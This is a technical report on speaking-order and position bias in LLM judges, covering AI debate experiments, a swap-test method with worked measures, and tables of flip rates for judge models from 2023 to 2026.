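- **Use both speaking orders for every motion.** Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had people judge debates about four detective stories, and the same side opened in every version of a story. In such a design, an apparent advantage for the first or second speaker could come from the stories.
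- **Repeat some debates and verdicts without changing anything.** Han, Zheng and Tang (2025), in *Debate-to-Detect*, had GPT-4o agents debate whether 200 news items were real. Reversing the speaking order changed 12 verdicts, and replacing the sides' names with "Supporter" and "Skeptic" changed 9. But the agents' wording varied from run to run, and the test included no plain repeats, so some of these verdicts might have changed anyway.
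- **Let the debaters exchange sides if they differ in skill.** Otherwise a preference for Pro is impossible to tell from a better Pro debater. This doubles the number of debates per motion to four.
- **Count debates, not prompts.** Four labelings of one debate are not four independent tests of speaking order. For an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point effect of speaking last, the operator needs roughly 390 debates with each side closing. For a twenty-point effect, about 100 are enough.

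An operator who has only an archive of past debates can still vary the labels freely but can't change the speaking order. The best available substitute for changing it is a sample balanced for who spoke last and who won, like Liu and colleagues' sample.

Even the full design gives only one number for speaking last, which combines the effect of the position with the effect of the changed speeches. Human verdicts on both debates can help separate the two.

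## Whether the last speaker wins by answering everyone else

GPT-4 preferred the last team in four-team debates, so Liang and colleagues conjectured that a speaker gains by refuting others who can't reply. But a judge may also favour the last speech merely because it comes last, regardless of its rebuttals. Most of the evidence on this question comes from experiments that reorder material in which nobody replies to anyone.

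### Three accounts and their predictions

Ben speaks last in the debate about the high street and points out that the car park behind the church shuts at six. Suppose the judge names him the winner.

On the *better-arguments* account, Ben really did debate better. He had heard Ada's whole case, so he could find its weakest point and answer it. The judge is right to name him the winner, even if the format was unfair to Ada.

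On the *unanswered-rebuttal* account, the judge counts Ben's point as won because nobody answered it. Ada could have suggested keeping the car park open until midnight, but she had no turn left, and the judge does not check whether that reply would have defeated Ben's point.

On the *late-text* account, the judge favours whatever it reads last. If so, Ben would have gained just as much from a closing speech that only repeated his opening.

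| Change to the debate | Better arguments | Unanswered rebuttal | Late text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the last speech | The advantage passes to the new last speaker, and careful human judges agree | The advantage passes to the new last speaker, but careful human judges disagree | The advantage passes to the new last speaker, whatever that speech contains |
| Swap two independent arguments | No effect | No effect | The judge favours the argument that now comes last |
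| Have both sides write at once, then swap their speeches on the page | No effect | No effect | The judge favours the side that now comes last on the page |

The operator would learn little from cutting Ben's closing speech. The debate would then end with Ada's remark that the car park is half empty, giving her the last reply, the unanswered point and the final lines on the page, so all three accounts lead us to expect a shift towards her. A more informative test is to keep the speech at the same length but replace its rebuttals with a restatement of Ben's own case. Ben then keeps his advantage if the judge favours late text and loses most of it otherwise.

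The better-arguments and unanswered-rebuttal accounts are the hardest to tell apart, because the LLM judge should behave the same way under both. They differ on whether its verdict is correct. To find out whether it is, the operator needs human judges who consider how Ada might have replied, as WUDC judges are asked to do in their manual. Both accounts can also be true, each explaining part of the preference.

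A last speaker can have an advantage even when the judge has no preference for later text. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) shows this in a simplified debate, in which two debaters each propose an answer and then reveal facts to a judge, who estimates the true answer from them. A debater who knows the opponent can't react can make much bolder claims. Suppose with the best play on both sides, the judge's estimate ends at 0.4 when the debater who wants it low speaks last, and at 0.6 when the debater who wants it high does. If both proposed answers lie between those values, the debater who argues second gains an expected payoff equal to the distance between the two answers.

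The size of the gap also limits how accurate the debate can be. If the true answer is 0.5, the judge is off by 0.1, half the gap, whichever debater speaks last. The paper concludes, as a rule of thumb, that a debate is probably far from promoting the truth when reversing the speaking order greatly changes the debaters' payoffs. A strong order effect is therefore a warning about the debate even if the judge reads every part equally carefully.

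### Reordering material that contains no replies

If order changes a verdict on texts that don't answer one another, rebuttal can't explain the change. Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, tested this with six real Polish criminal cases, which they simplified and translated into English. Each case had a statement of the charges, a part suggesting guilt and a part suggesting innocence. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 read the last two parts in one order or the other and rated the defendant's guilt from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty). Each model gave 720 final ratings with the basic prompt.

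The model rated guilt after reading everything, and in half of the trials it also gave a rating after the first part. The figures for people come from an earlier experiment that tested judges, prosecutors, defence attorneys and people without legal training on the same cases.

| Judge | Ratings per case | Final rating, innocence part last | Final rating, guilt part last | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
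| People | One | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 |
| People | Two | 4.00 | 5.77 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o | One | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 |
| GPT-4o | Two | 4.24 | 6.04 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | One | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.2 | Two | 4.75 | 5.35 | 0.60 |

In every comparison, evidence had more influence when it came last. Averaged over the two procedures, the effect was about 1.5 points for GPT-4o, 1.3 for people and 0.4 for GPT-5.2. Each part was worded the same in both orders, so the effect could not have come from the later part answering the earlier one better.

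An LLM judge usually reads a whole debate before deciding, so the single ratings are the closer match, and in those GPT-5.2 showed very little order effect. Its raw difference of 0.23 also depends on which cases came up in each condition. A rough adjustment using the paper's test statistics reduces it to about 0.1, which chance could explain. GPT-5.2's order effect came mostly from the trials in which it had already given a rating halfway through.

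Bessis and colleagues also tried three changes to the general instructions. They told the model to act as an impartial legal expert, to take its time and reason carefully, or to be ready to justify its rating from details of the case. Asking for care reduced GPT-4o's order effect by about 0.3 points but did not reliably change GPT-5.2's. Asking GPT-5.2 to be ready to justify its rating increased its order effect by about 0.4 points, roughly doubling it. None of the prompts removed the effect in either model.

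The study measured ratings of guilt rather than choices between debaters, and a one-point shift matters only when a case is near the threshold for a guilty verdict. Still, the study shows that late text can carry extra weight even when it rebuts nothing, and that this extra weight can be smaller in a later model.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, found an effect in the same direction in a different setting. Ten copies of a model each answered a reasoning question independently, then read all the answers and could revise their own. The researchers knew the correct answers, so they could compare the usual fixed order with one that put the correct answers at the end, which they call "Truth Last".

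| Model | Task | Correct with the usual order | Correct with Truth Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Logical deduction | 41.2% | 64.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Logical deduction | 70.4% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Logical deduction | 87.2% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Mathematics | 76.4% | 76.4% |
| Qwen-plus | Logical deduction | 94.0% | 94.0% |

Grouping the correct answers together probably doesn't explain the gain from putting them last, because putting them all first also groups them, and that lowered accuracy. "Truth First" is described as the better order in one sentence of the paper, but the results contradict this. The gain was largest for models that often got the question wrong and disappeared for some that were usually right.

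In a further test on three questions, Zhang and colleagues took 40 correct and 40 incorrect answers, placed all the answers of one kind first, and then added the others after them. Twenty late answers were enough to change the outcome by 50%, even with 40 earlier answers against them, whether the late answers were right or wrong.

These results don't show that models always favor later text. *Same evidence, different judgments* (2026) tested models with a correct and a conflicting passage in both orders. The effect of swapping them ranged from −11.4 to +55.6 percentage points across six combinations of model and dataset, so its direction varied. When an image conflicted with a text, the image had more weight if it came last in all six combinations. Telling the model to trust the image left the effect at 89% to 145% of its original size, which is consistent with the weak effect of prompts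 in the criminal cases.

Other comparisons are just as mixed. In *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026), models were generally better at following the more up-to-date of two conflicting sources when it came later in the prompt, but order made little difference to the Gemma models. In *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026), Qwen3-8B and Open-Mistral-7B, which were easily misled by conflicting evidence, did better when the correct evidence came first. Models trained to reason at length before answering were generally less sensitive to order.

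### Cutting a speech, or speaking at once

The closest test of removing a last speech is an experiment with simulated jurors. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) compares language models' verdicts with and without a statement from the defendant. Between 70% and 80% of the verdicts stayed the same. A statement could also hurt the defendant. One GPT-4o-mini juror found the defendant not guilty without it, but after reading it, the juror objected to the defendant's "position of privilege and manner". An extra speech for one side is evidently not enough to win most cases. But a defendant's expression of regret differs from a rebuttal, so the result is weak evidence about a debater who uses the last turn to attack.

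Simultaneous speeches should remove the advantage of answering last. The 2025 study by Carro and colleagues had the same models debate both simultaneously and in turn, then compared their Elo scores, which rate each debater's strength based on wins and losses. The ranking stayed mostly the same, though GPT-4o was clearly more persuasive when both sides wrote at once and Gemini 2.0 Flash was more persuasive when they took turns. Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 changed little. Because these scores rate the models and not the speaking positions, the comparison doesn't show how much speaking last helps.

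Average accuracy can also hide position bias. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) gives the same reason as Liang and colleagues for expecting a last-speaker advantage. The researchers also had debates judged in both orders, because *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) had reported judges that kept choosing answer A after the arguments were swapped. This made no significant difference to average accuracy, but that doesn't rule out a strong preference for one position. If the correct answer is equally often A and B, a judge that always chooses A is right half the time, both before and after every pair is swapped.

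### Why the first speaker leads when agents vote

One recent experiment seems to contradict all of this. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) found that when agents debate in turn and then vote, the first speaker influences them most. Each team had one strong model and two copies of a weaker one. The agents answered multiple-choice questions over four rounds, each reading everything before it, and the majority answer in the last round became the team's answer. The researchers tested ten pairings of models on 798 questions, with the strong agent speaking either before or after both weak agents.

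The strong model had more influence on the team's answer when it spoke first. On questions where the strong and weak models gave different answers when working alone, and the team gave one of those two answers, the team chose the strong model's answer 79.8% of the time when that model spoke first and 58.8% when it spoke last. The team's accuracy fell much less, from 68.8% to 66.4%.

Unlike these agents, an outside judge reads a finished transcript, has no answer to defend and takes no part in the debate. In the voting teams, the opening answer is in the context for everything that follows, so if the strong agent opens, both weak agents read its reasoning before answering. If the strong agent speaks last, the second weak agent has already read the first one's answer, and the two may have already agreed on the same mistake. In that case, the strong agent has to get at least one of them to change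 its vote to win, since they hold two of the three votes.

The size of the effect therefore reflects both speaking early and not facing an existing majority. Xu and colleagues always kept the weak agents next to each other, so their comparison can't separate the two. Their other results suggest that agents defer to what their teammates have already said. When the strong agent was instructed to be less agreeable, its influence from the last position rose by 9.6 percentage points and the team's accuracy by 1.6. The disadvantage of speaking last was also smaller when the strong model was much more capable than the weak ones.

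Xu and colleagues reconcile their result with Zhang and colleagues' by noting that changing the order of a turn-by-turn debate changes the answers themselves. Zhang and colleagues reordered finished answers, and the later ones had more influence. An operator who lets models discuss a case before voting should therefore worry about the first speaker, while one who has a single judge read a transcript has more reason to check the last.

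### The detective debates

People who judged debates from outside also favored the first speaker. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues had 369 people read debates about detective stories, in which one side accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Each side described the events, made its accusation and then gave a rebuttal, so the side that spoke second also had the last word. People chose correctly 63% of the time when the side with the true answer spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In debates without deliberate rhetorical manipulation, the figures were 75% and 32%.

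The paper attributes this to speaking order because the true side spoke first in half of the stories. But there were only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order. The next table shows accuracy by story for the 242 people whose written reasons the researchers analysed.

| Story | The true side spoke | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| *Our Quarterback Is Missing* | First | 72% |
| *The Diamond Necklace* | First | 66% |
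| *The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy* | Second | 51% |
| *The Missing Briefcase* | Second | 29% |

The two stories in which the true side opened may have been easier. Even if order had no effect, the two easiest of the four stories would both fall in that group one time in six. The reported probability of less than 0.001 treats the participants as independent tests, but adding more people can't separate a story's difficulty from its order. In *The Diamond Necklace*, for instance, the culprit's heels left marks on the floor, and 85% of those who relied on physical evidence chose correctly.

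Six language models, among them Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, also judged the same four unmanipulated debates. The researchers used these verdicts to select debates and didn't analyse them for the effect of speaking order. By this report's count, the models favoured the second speaker in 15 of 24 verdicts, while people favoured the first speaker in 51 of 72. Both groups were right about half the time. The models' result could easily be luck, but people and models leaned in opposite directions on identical texts, so the quality of the debates can't explain the difference between them.

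If people favour the first speaker in some debate formats, a perfectly neutral LLM judge will seem to favour the last speaker in those formats when measured against human verdicts.

### Order effects in human judgment

When people hear two sides of a case, the order can favor either the first or the second, depending on timing. In 1959 Norman Miller and Donald Campbell rearranged the transcript of a damages trial into two blocks, one for each side. When a week passed between the blocks and people gave their opinions right after the second, the second side had the advantage. When the blocks came one after the other and people gave their opinions a week later, the first side did. With no delays, or with a week's delay at both points, neither side gained much. Forgetting can explain the second side's advantage, because after a week people remember little of the first side's case while the second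 is still fresh.

A language model has the whole transcript in its input when it decides, so it doesn't forget earlier arguments as time passes. But Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn's 1992 belief-adjustment model shows how recency can arise without forgetting. In that model, people start from their current belief and adjust it for each new piece of evidence. Evidence against a claim lowers their belief by a fraction of its current level, and evidence for the claim raises it by a fraction of the remaining distance to certainty.

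Suppose someone starts with a belief of 0.5 and each piece of evidence has a strength of 0.4. If the favourable evidence comes first, the belief rises to 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.70, and the unfavourable evidence then cuts it to 0.70 × 0.6 = 0.42. In the other order, it falls to 0.30 and then rises to 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.70 = 0.58. Both times, the belief ends up on the side of the later piece, which shifts it further because the earlier piece has already moved it the other way.

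Hogarth and Einhorn expected recency when people update their opinion after every item. They predicted that short, simple material can produce primacy instead when people judge only once, at the end. The criminal cases fit the first prediction, since asking for a rating halfway through increased recency in people and in both GPT models. Bessis and colleagues also describe a 2005 experiment in which late incriminating evidence led to more guilty verdicts, even though jurors had been told to withhold judgment until the end. The experimenters attributed this to memory.

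Experienced debate judges might do better, and the panels at the 22 championship debates that GPT-4 also judged showed no sign of favouring the last team to speak. They gave opening teams 24 of the 38 winning places and Closing Opposition, which speaks last, only six. If the opening and closing halves were equally good, chance would give either half a lead that large about one time in twelve. The figures are therefore weak evidence that speaking early helps, and they don't suggest that speaking last does. They come from knockout rounds with strong teams and only a few motions, so they may not hold for ordinary tournament debates.

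### The standing of each account

Last speakers probably do win some debates by arguing better, since being able to answer everyone else is a real advantage, and debate.org's audiences did usually side with whoever spoke last. But this doesn't explain GPT-4's verdicts on the championship debates well. If Closing Opposition had debated best in most of them, expert panels with time to discuss each debate should have noticed, yet they advanced that team least often. The panels could have missed this only by discounting the last speech far too heavily.

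The late-text account has the most direct support, because GPT-4o and several smaller models gave extra weight to late material that replied to nothing. The shift was modest, a point or so on a ten-point scale, but if a judge rates four strong teams almost equally, even a small lean can decide nearly every debate in the same direction. That could explain a judge that chose the last team 56 times out of 66. However, the lean varies widely between models, and nobody has run the championship debates and the reordered evidence on the same version of GPT-4. GPT-5.2 showed a much smaller effect, so current judges may not share the lean.

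The central idea in Liang and colleagues' conjecture, that the last speaker has an advantage because nobody can answer their rebuttals, is plausible but untested. Theoretical work shows that a last turn with no reply can be an advantage. GPT-4's written assessment of the water debate also included criticism of a team for leaving points unanswered, though the team may have had no chance to answer some of them. None of the experiments with independent material can test this explanation, because they contain no rebuttals.

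*Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) presents the same counterargument to a model both as a reply in a conversation and side by side with the answer it disputes. An operator can adapt this comparison to test whether the last speaker in a debate wins by answering the other side. The operator could write two closing speeches of the same length, one that answers the other side by name and one that makes the same points as part of the speaker's own case, and put each in the same place in the transcript. If the judge favours the speech only when it is a reply, its late position can't be the reason. The operator can then add the answer that the other side had no chance to give, as a note above the transcript so that it doesn't become the last word. If the judge changes its verdict after reading the note, it had mistaken a point that nobody had answered for one that couldn't be answered.

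## Measuring position bias in pairwise verdicts, and its size from 2023 to 2026

Position bias is much easier to measure in pairwise judging than in debates, because an operator can swap two finished answers without changing their wording. This swap test is the usual method, and judges have done much better on it since 2023. In one comparison on identical material, swapping the answers changed 37 of every 100 verdicts beyond chance for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but at most 6 for any of five models from 2026. Some judges still in use are strongly biased, though, and the same judge can appear almost neutral in one test and extremely biased in another.

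### The swap test

The test needs a set of questions, each with a pair of answers. The questions and answers should come from the kind of material the judge will later evaluate.

1. Show the judge each pair and record which answer it prefers. Choose the order at random, so that the better answers, or those of one model, don't always come first.
2. Exchange the two answers, leave the rest of the prompt alone, and ask again in a new request.
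3. Translate the letters back into answers. A judge that replies "A" both times has chosen a different answer each time.
4. Send the prompt from step 1 again without any change.
5. Count the pairs on which the judge chose the same answer in both orders, the first place in both, and the second place in both. Count ties separately.

Step 4 is easy to forget, but it matters because a model can change its verdict on an identical prompt. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had four judges repeat their verdicts ten times at temperature 0. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 user prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped only 0.13% of its verdicts, but Gemini 2.5 Pro flipped 4.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 5% and 10%. The operator should also turn off caching for this step, as Norman and colleagues did, because the service may otherwise return stored replies, which would make the judge look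 perfectly stable.

The operator also has to rename the assistants, as Zheng and colleagues did, because swapping the answers usually leaves the name "Assistant A" on whichever answer comes first.

### Three measures and 100 pairs

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers in both orders, with no ties. It chooses the same answer both times for 70 pairs, whichever answer comes first for 8, and whichever comes second for 22.

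The *flip rate* is the share of pairs on which the judge's preferred answer changes when the two answers swap positions. Here it is (8 + 22) / 100 = 30%.

The *first-place share minus one half* shows which place the judge favours. Each of the 70 consistent pairs adds one verdict to each place, because the preferred answer came first once and second once. Each of the 8 always-first pairs adds two verdicts to the first place, which therefore has 70 + 2 × 8 = 86 of the 200 verdicts, or 43%. The first-place share minus one half is −7 percentage points, and the minus sign means that the judge favours the second place. Half the difference between the percentages of always-first and always-second pairs gives the same result, (8 − 22) / 2 = −7.

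*Excess flips* are the percentage of verdicts that change when the answers are swapped, minus the percentage that change when the same prompt is repeated. If a judge changes 30% of its verdicts on swapping and 5% on repetition, its excess is 25 percentage points.

A second judge shows why one measure isn't enough.

| | First judge | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer both times | 70 | 70 |
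| First place both times | 8 | 15 |
| Second place both times | 22 | 15 |
| Flip rate | 30% | 30% |
| Second-place share | 57% | 50% |
| First-place share minus one half | −7 points | 0 |
| Excess flips, if repetition flips 5% | 25 points | 25 points |

The second judge chooses each position exactly half the time, but the order decides as many of its verdicts as it does for the first judge. It favours the first position on some pairs and the second on others, so the two biases cancel out in the total. If repeating the comparisons without swapping the order had also changed 30% of its verdicts, the excess would be zero and the flips would be ordinary noise.

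*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) introduced the excess for judges of this kind and showed that it slightly understates the effect of order. When chance and order both change a verdict, the two changes cancel and the verdict looks unchanged. If the two act independently, the excess equals *q* × (1 − 2*r*), where *q* is the share of verdicts that order alone would change and *r* is the share that repetition changes. In the example, 25 = *q* × 0.9, so *q* is about 28 points. The error grows with *r*, so it is small for a stable judge.

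A hundred pairs give only a rough estimate. For a flip rate of 30%, the 95% margin of error is about plus or minus nine points. The direction of the bias is somewhat clearer. If the judge had no overall preference for either position, chance would split 30 flips at least as unevenly as 8 and 22 in only about one test in 60.

### The results of 2023

In the early swap test by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65.0% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46.2% and Claude-v1 on 23.8%. The answers in each pair were so similar that people sometimes couldn't tell them apart, so the figures are closer to a worst case than to an average.

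Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) showed in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* that the order of the answers could reverse the result of a comparison between two models. They compared ChatGPT with Vicuna-13B, a much smaller open model, on 80 questions and also used ChatGPT as the judge. Vicuna won 2 questions when its answers came first and 66 when the same answers came second, even though the prompt told the judge to make sure that the order didn't affect its judgment.

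With GPT-4 as the judge, Vicuna won 41 questions when its answer came first and 19 when it came second, and swapping the order changed 46.3% of the verdicts. When Vicuna's opponent was Alpaca-13B, a weaker model, swapping changed only 5.0%. The flip rate therefore depends on the answers being compared as well as on the judge.

The two studies also found bias in opposite directions. In Zheng and colleagues' test, GPT-3.5 chose whichever answer came first in both orders for 50.0% of pairs, and whichever came second for 1.2%. In Wang and colleagues' test, ChatGPT, a version of GPT-3.5, strongly favoured the second answer. The difference may come from the prompts, since Zheng and colleagues asked for an explanation and then a verdict, while Wang and colleagues asked for two scores and then an explanation. But the answers being judged also differed, and perhaps the exact version of the model,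 so this comparison can't establish the cause. An operator who rewrites a prompt should still run the swap test again, because even the direction of the bias may change.

### Twenty-one judges in the spring of 2026

Norman and colleagues ran the broadest recent test, examining 21 models from nine providers in March and April 2026. They measured position bias as the absolute difference between the first-place share and one half on MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons of chatbot answers that people had also judged. The results ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model. For 17 of the models, they also measured flip rates on MT-Bench and on JudgeBench, whose 350 pairs include mathematics and coding problems and have an objectively correct choice.

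The table shows 12 of the 21 judges. The last column gives the share of repeated MT-Bench verdicts that matched the judge's most common verdict on the same pair.

| Judge | Position bias | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench | Matches own majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.002 | not measured | not measured | not measured |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 97.9% |
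| Kimi K2.5 | 0.004 | 9.5% | 12.1% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.013 | 13.7% | 19.6% | 94.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.015 | 4.1% | 8.5% | 97.2% |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% | 94.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.0% | 98.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.041 | 12.3% | 16.4% | 96.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.047 | 12.7% | 38.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 11.4% | 10.5% | 96.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% | 99.4% |
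| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% | 99.5% |

The flip rate averaged 9.9% on MT-Bench and 17.3% on the harder JudgeBench, though Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less often on JudgeBench. GPT-4o-mini's rate tripled from MT-Bench to JudgeBench, so a test on easy material alone would have missed most of its sensitivity to order.

Minimax M2.7 and Qwen 3 8B are real instances of the two judges in the example. They flipped almost equally often on MT-Bench, but Minimax had hardly any overall preference for either position. It was also much less stable. Based on its agreement with its own majority verdict, two identical requests would have given different verdicts on up to about 11% of pairs, compared with 1% for Qwen. The excess of flips over this instability is therefore roughly 7 points for Minimax and 18 for Qwen. Repeating each request and taking the majority verdict could reduce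 Minimax's flips but would do almost nothing for Qwen's.

Qwen and Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest position biases of all the judges, but also the highest test-retest reliability, at 0.992 and 0.988 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement between repeated runs. Norman and colleagues call this pattern the consistency-bias paradox. It is less paradoxical than the name suggests, because a judge that always picked the first answer would also have perfect reliability. But many evaluations of judges report reliability without a swap test, and these two judges would rank at the top of them.

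Agreement with people is almost as uninformative about position bias. On MT-Bench comparisons that people had not called a tie, Qwen 3 8B agreed with them 81.0% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84.9%, a difference of only about four points, although one judge flipped five times as often as the other.

Norman and colleagues recommend checking that judges with a reliability above 0.95 have a position bias below 0.10. That limit is generous, because at a bias of 0.10 the answer shown first wins 60% of verdicts and the answer shown second wins 40%. A model's win rate could therefore change by 20 points when its answers move from one position to the other.

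Some values in the bias column are also too high. If every verdict names one of the two answers, the bias can't exceed half the flip rate, because each flip adds at most half a point. Qwen's flip rate is 18.9%, so its bias could be at most 0.095, but the reported value is twice that. The values for Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also exceed half their flip rates.

Ties may explain this. MT-Bench allows them, and if a tie counts as the first answer not winning, a judge with no position preference that declares ties 10% of the time would get a bias of 0.05. The figures may also come from a formula that omits the halving. GPT-5.4's 0.083 therefore doesn't reliably show that it favours one position by 8 points. The flip rates don't depend on that calculation, so they are a better guide to these judges' position bias.

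Norman and colleagues turned off the models' built-in reasoning, or limited it as far as the providers allowed, to keep the comparison fair. Gemini 2.5 Pro could still use up to 128 tokens of reasoning while Gemini 2.5 Flash had none, which may explain part of the large gap between them. GPT-5.4 may flip more or less often than the table suggests if an operator lets it reason at length.

### Excess flips in October 2026

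Lukassen and colleagues made the cleanest comparison between older and newer judges, because they gave every judge the same pairs and the same prompt. They took 439 questions on subjects from coding to role play, each with two answers, one of which a published dataset marks as better. The prompt asked for a short explanation and a verdict, didn't allow ties, and told the judge to ignore the order of the answers. They ran each judge on every pair three times, twice in one order and once in the other.

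| Judge | Changed on swapping | Changed on repetition | Excess per 100 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41% | 4% | 37 | 32 to 42 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 26% | 5% | 21 | 17 to 25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 15% | 9% | 6 | 2 to 9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 15% | 9% | 6 | 2 to 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 7% | 4% | 3 | 1 to 6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 5% | 2% | 3 | 1 to 5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4% | 3% | 1 | −1 to 3 |

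The last five models are from 2026. For Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen3.8-27B, more than half of the flips are noise from repetition alone. Someone who ran only steps 1 to 3 of the swap test would report a flip rate of 15% for each model and wrongly attribute all of it to the order.

Both older judges favoured the first answer. When an answer moved from first position to second, its share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdicts fell by about 40 percentage points. Among the newer judges, only Qwen3.8-27B noticeably favoured the first answer, by six to eight points.

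This comparison could overstate the newer models' improvement. All the pairs come from public datasets, so the newer models may have seen some of them in training, along with the label of the better answer. The comparison also includes only two older judges. Still, the drop from 37 and 21 to 6 or less is far too large to be due to chance, and the results for Norman and colleagues' steadiest judges are consistent with it.

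Position bias persists in *typed decision models*, a newer kind of judge. These models receive a question with a fixed set of options and return a probability for each option without writing any text. Many are language models retrained for this purpose. They are attractive as judges because the typical 2026 LLM judge in the study cost 37 times as much per verdict. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight typed decision models and found position bias in all of them, with an excess ranging from 8 points for Jev 1.13 and Perplexity Decider to 24 for Tev1 4B.

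Six of the eight judges repeated more than 99.7% of their verdicts on identical prompts, so they are also consistent but biased. Perplexity Decider also shows a hidden effect. Moving an answer to second place did not change its share of the verdicts on average, but 8% of the individual verdicts flipped.

The study doesn't show why these models are more sensitive to order. The cause could be the retraining, the form of the request, or the missing explanation. Two of the typed models, Perplexity Decider and Clef, were derived from Qwen3.8-27B, which had an excess of 6 as an ordinary LLM judge. Perplexity Decider had an excess of 8 and Clef had 14. Perplexity Decider's difference from Qwen is well within the margin of error, but Clef's suggests that something in the conversion made the bias worse.

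### The judge that nearly always chose the second summary

In *BayesJudge*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) found a far stronger bias in a model that other tests had rated as moderately biased. They drew 1,000 pairs of summaries from SummEval, which has summaries from 16 systems for each of 100 news articles. Both summaries in a pair covered the same article, and three judges compared them in both orders at temperature 0, with ties allowed.

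| Judge | First place both times | Second place both times | Other inconsistent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38 | 68 | 36 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 273 | 29 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 794 | 113 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever summary came second in both orders for 794 pairs, and whichever came first for one. It gave the same verdict in both orders for fewer than a tenth of the pairs.

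The paper also estimates the bias with a statistical model that separates it from answer quality. Let *θ* be how much better answer A is than answer B, and *β* the judge's preference for the first position. The log-odds that the judge chooses A are 2*θ* + 2*β* when A comes first and 2*θ* − 2*β* when it comes second. Subtracting the second from the first removes *θ* and leaves 4*β*. A test needs both orders because one order alone can't distinguish a judge that prefers the first position from a judge that has seen better answers there.

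The estimates of *β* were −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5. When two summaries are equally good, *θ* is zero and the odds that the judge picks the second one are e^(−2*β*), or about 5 to 4 for DeepSeek, 3 to 1 for GPT-4o-mini and 110 to 1 for Haiku.

A result this extreme is worth checking for simple mistakes. Forgetting to translate the letters back after the swap would not explain it. That mistake would make consistent verdicts look like flips, but the false flips would fall on both places, since human raters liked the two summaries about equally often. Nearly all of Haiku's flips fell on one place. A program that records "B" whenever it can't read a reply, however, would produce the same pattern as a real bias. In one of Ayyagari's pilot studies, the program couldn't extract a verdict from about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies. Nothing indicates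 that this happened with Haiku, but an operator who gets a split like 794 to 1 should read some of the raw replies before attributing it to the model.

### Why the same judge gets different figures

Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped on 12% of the pairs in MT-Bench, 16% in JudgeBench and at least 79% in SummEval. Random noise can't explain the gap, because Haiku was the most stable of the four judges in Ayyagari's repetitions. The tests used different material, prompts and measures, and each of these differences can change the result greatly.

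The material being judged matters because order has the most influence on close calls, where the answers are nearly equal or the judge is unsure. Summaries of the same article are often similar, while a benchmark that compares a strong chatbot with a weak one contains many easy decisions. But human raters called only 15% of the summary comparisons a tie, so close calls are unlikely to fully explain Haiku's position bias.

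Some prompts ask the judge to explain its verdict before giving it, and others ask for the verdict at once, with or without hidden reasoning. Some also allow ties, which can lower the flip rate if the judge uses them for close calls. Haiku evidently seldom declared ties on the summaries. Lukassen and colleagues allowed no ties, so their judges had to choose even when the answers were equally good, but the newer judges still rarely flipped.

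Measures of position bias aren't interchangeable. In the same set of replies, Claude Haiku 5.5 changed 15% of its verdicts when the order was swapped, which was 6 points more than when the same order was repeated, and it chose the two positions almost equally often. Before comparing two published figures, the operator has to know which measure each one uses, how it treats ties, and whether it subtracts the flips that come from repetition.

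These differences also make a published figure a limited guide to the bias on a new task. Haiku's 12% on chatbot answers would have been a poor forecast for summaries. Operators can get a better estimate by measuring the bias with their own pairs and prompt. A few hundred pairs, each judged three times, are enough to detect a bias of the size that matters in most uses.

### Effects on rankings

Noise affects a ranking differently from position bias because random flips go in both directions and largely cancel over hundreds of questions. Ayyagari found that although Gemini 2.5 Pro changed about 5% of its verdicts from run to run, the leading models on its leaderboard were the same in all ten runs, whether counting the top three, the top five or any other number. With the two noisier Claude Sonnet judges, the top three or top five changed in about half of the comparisons between runs.

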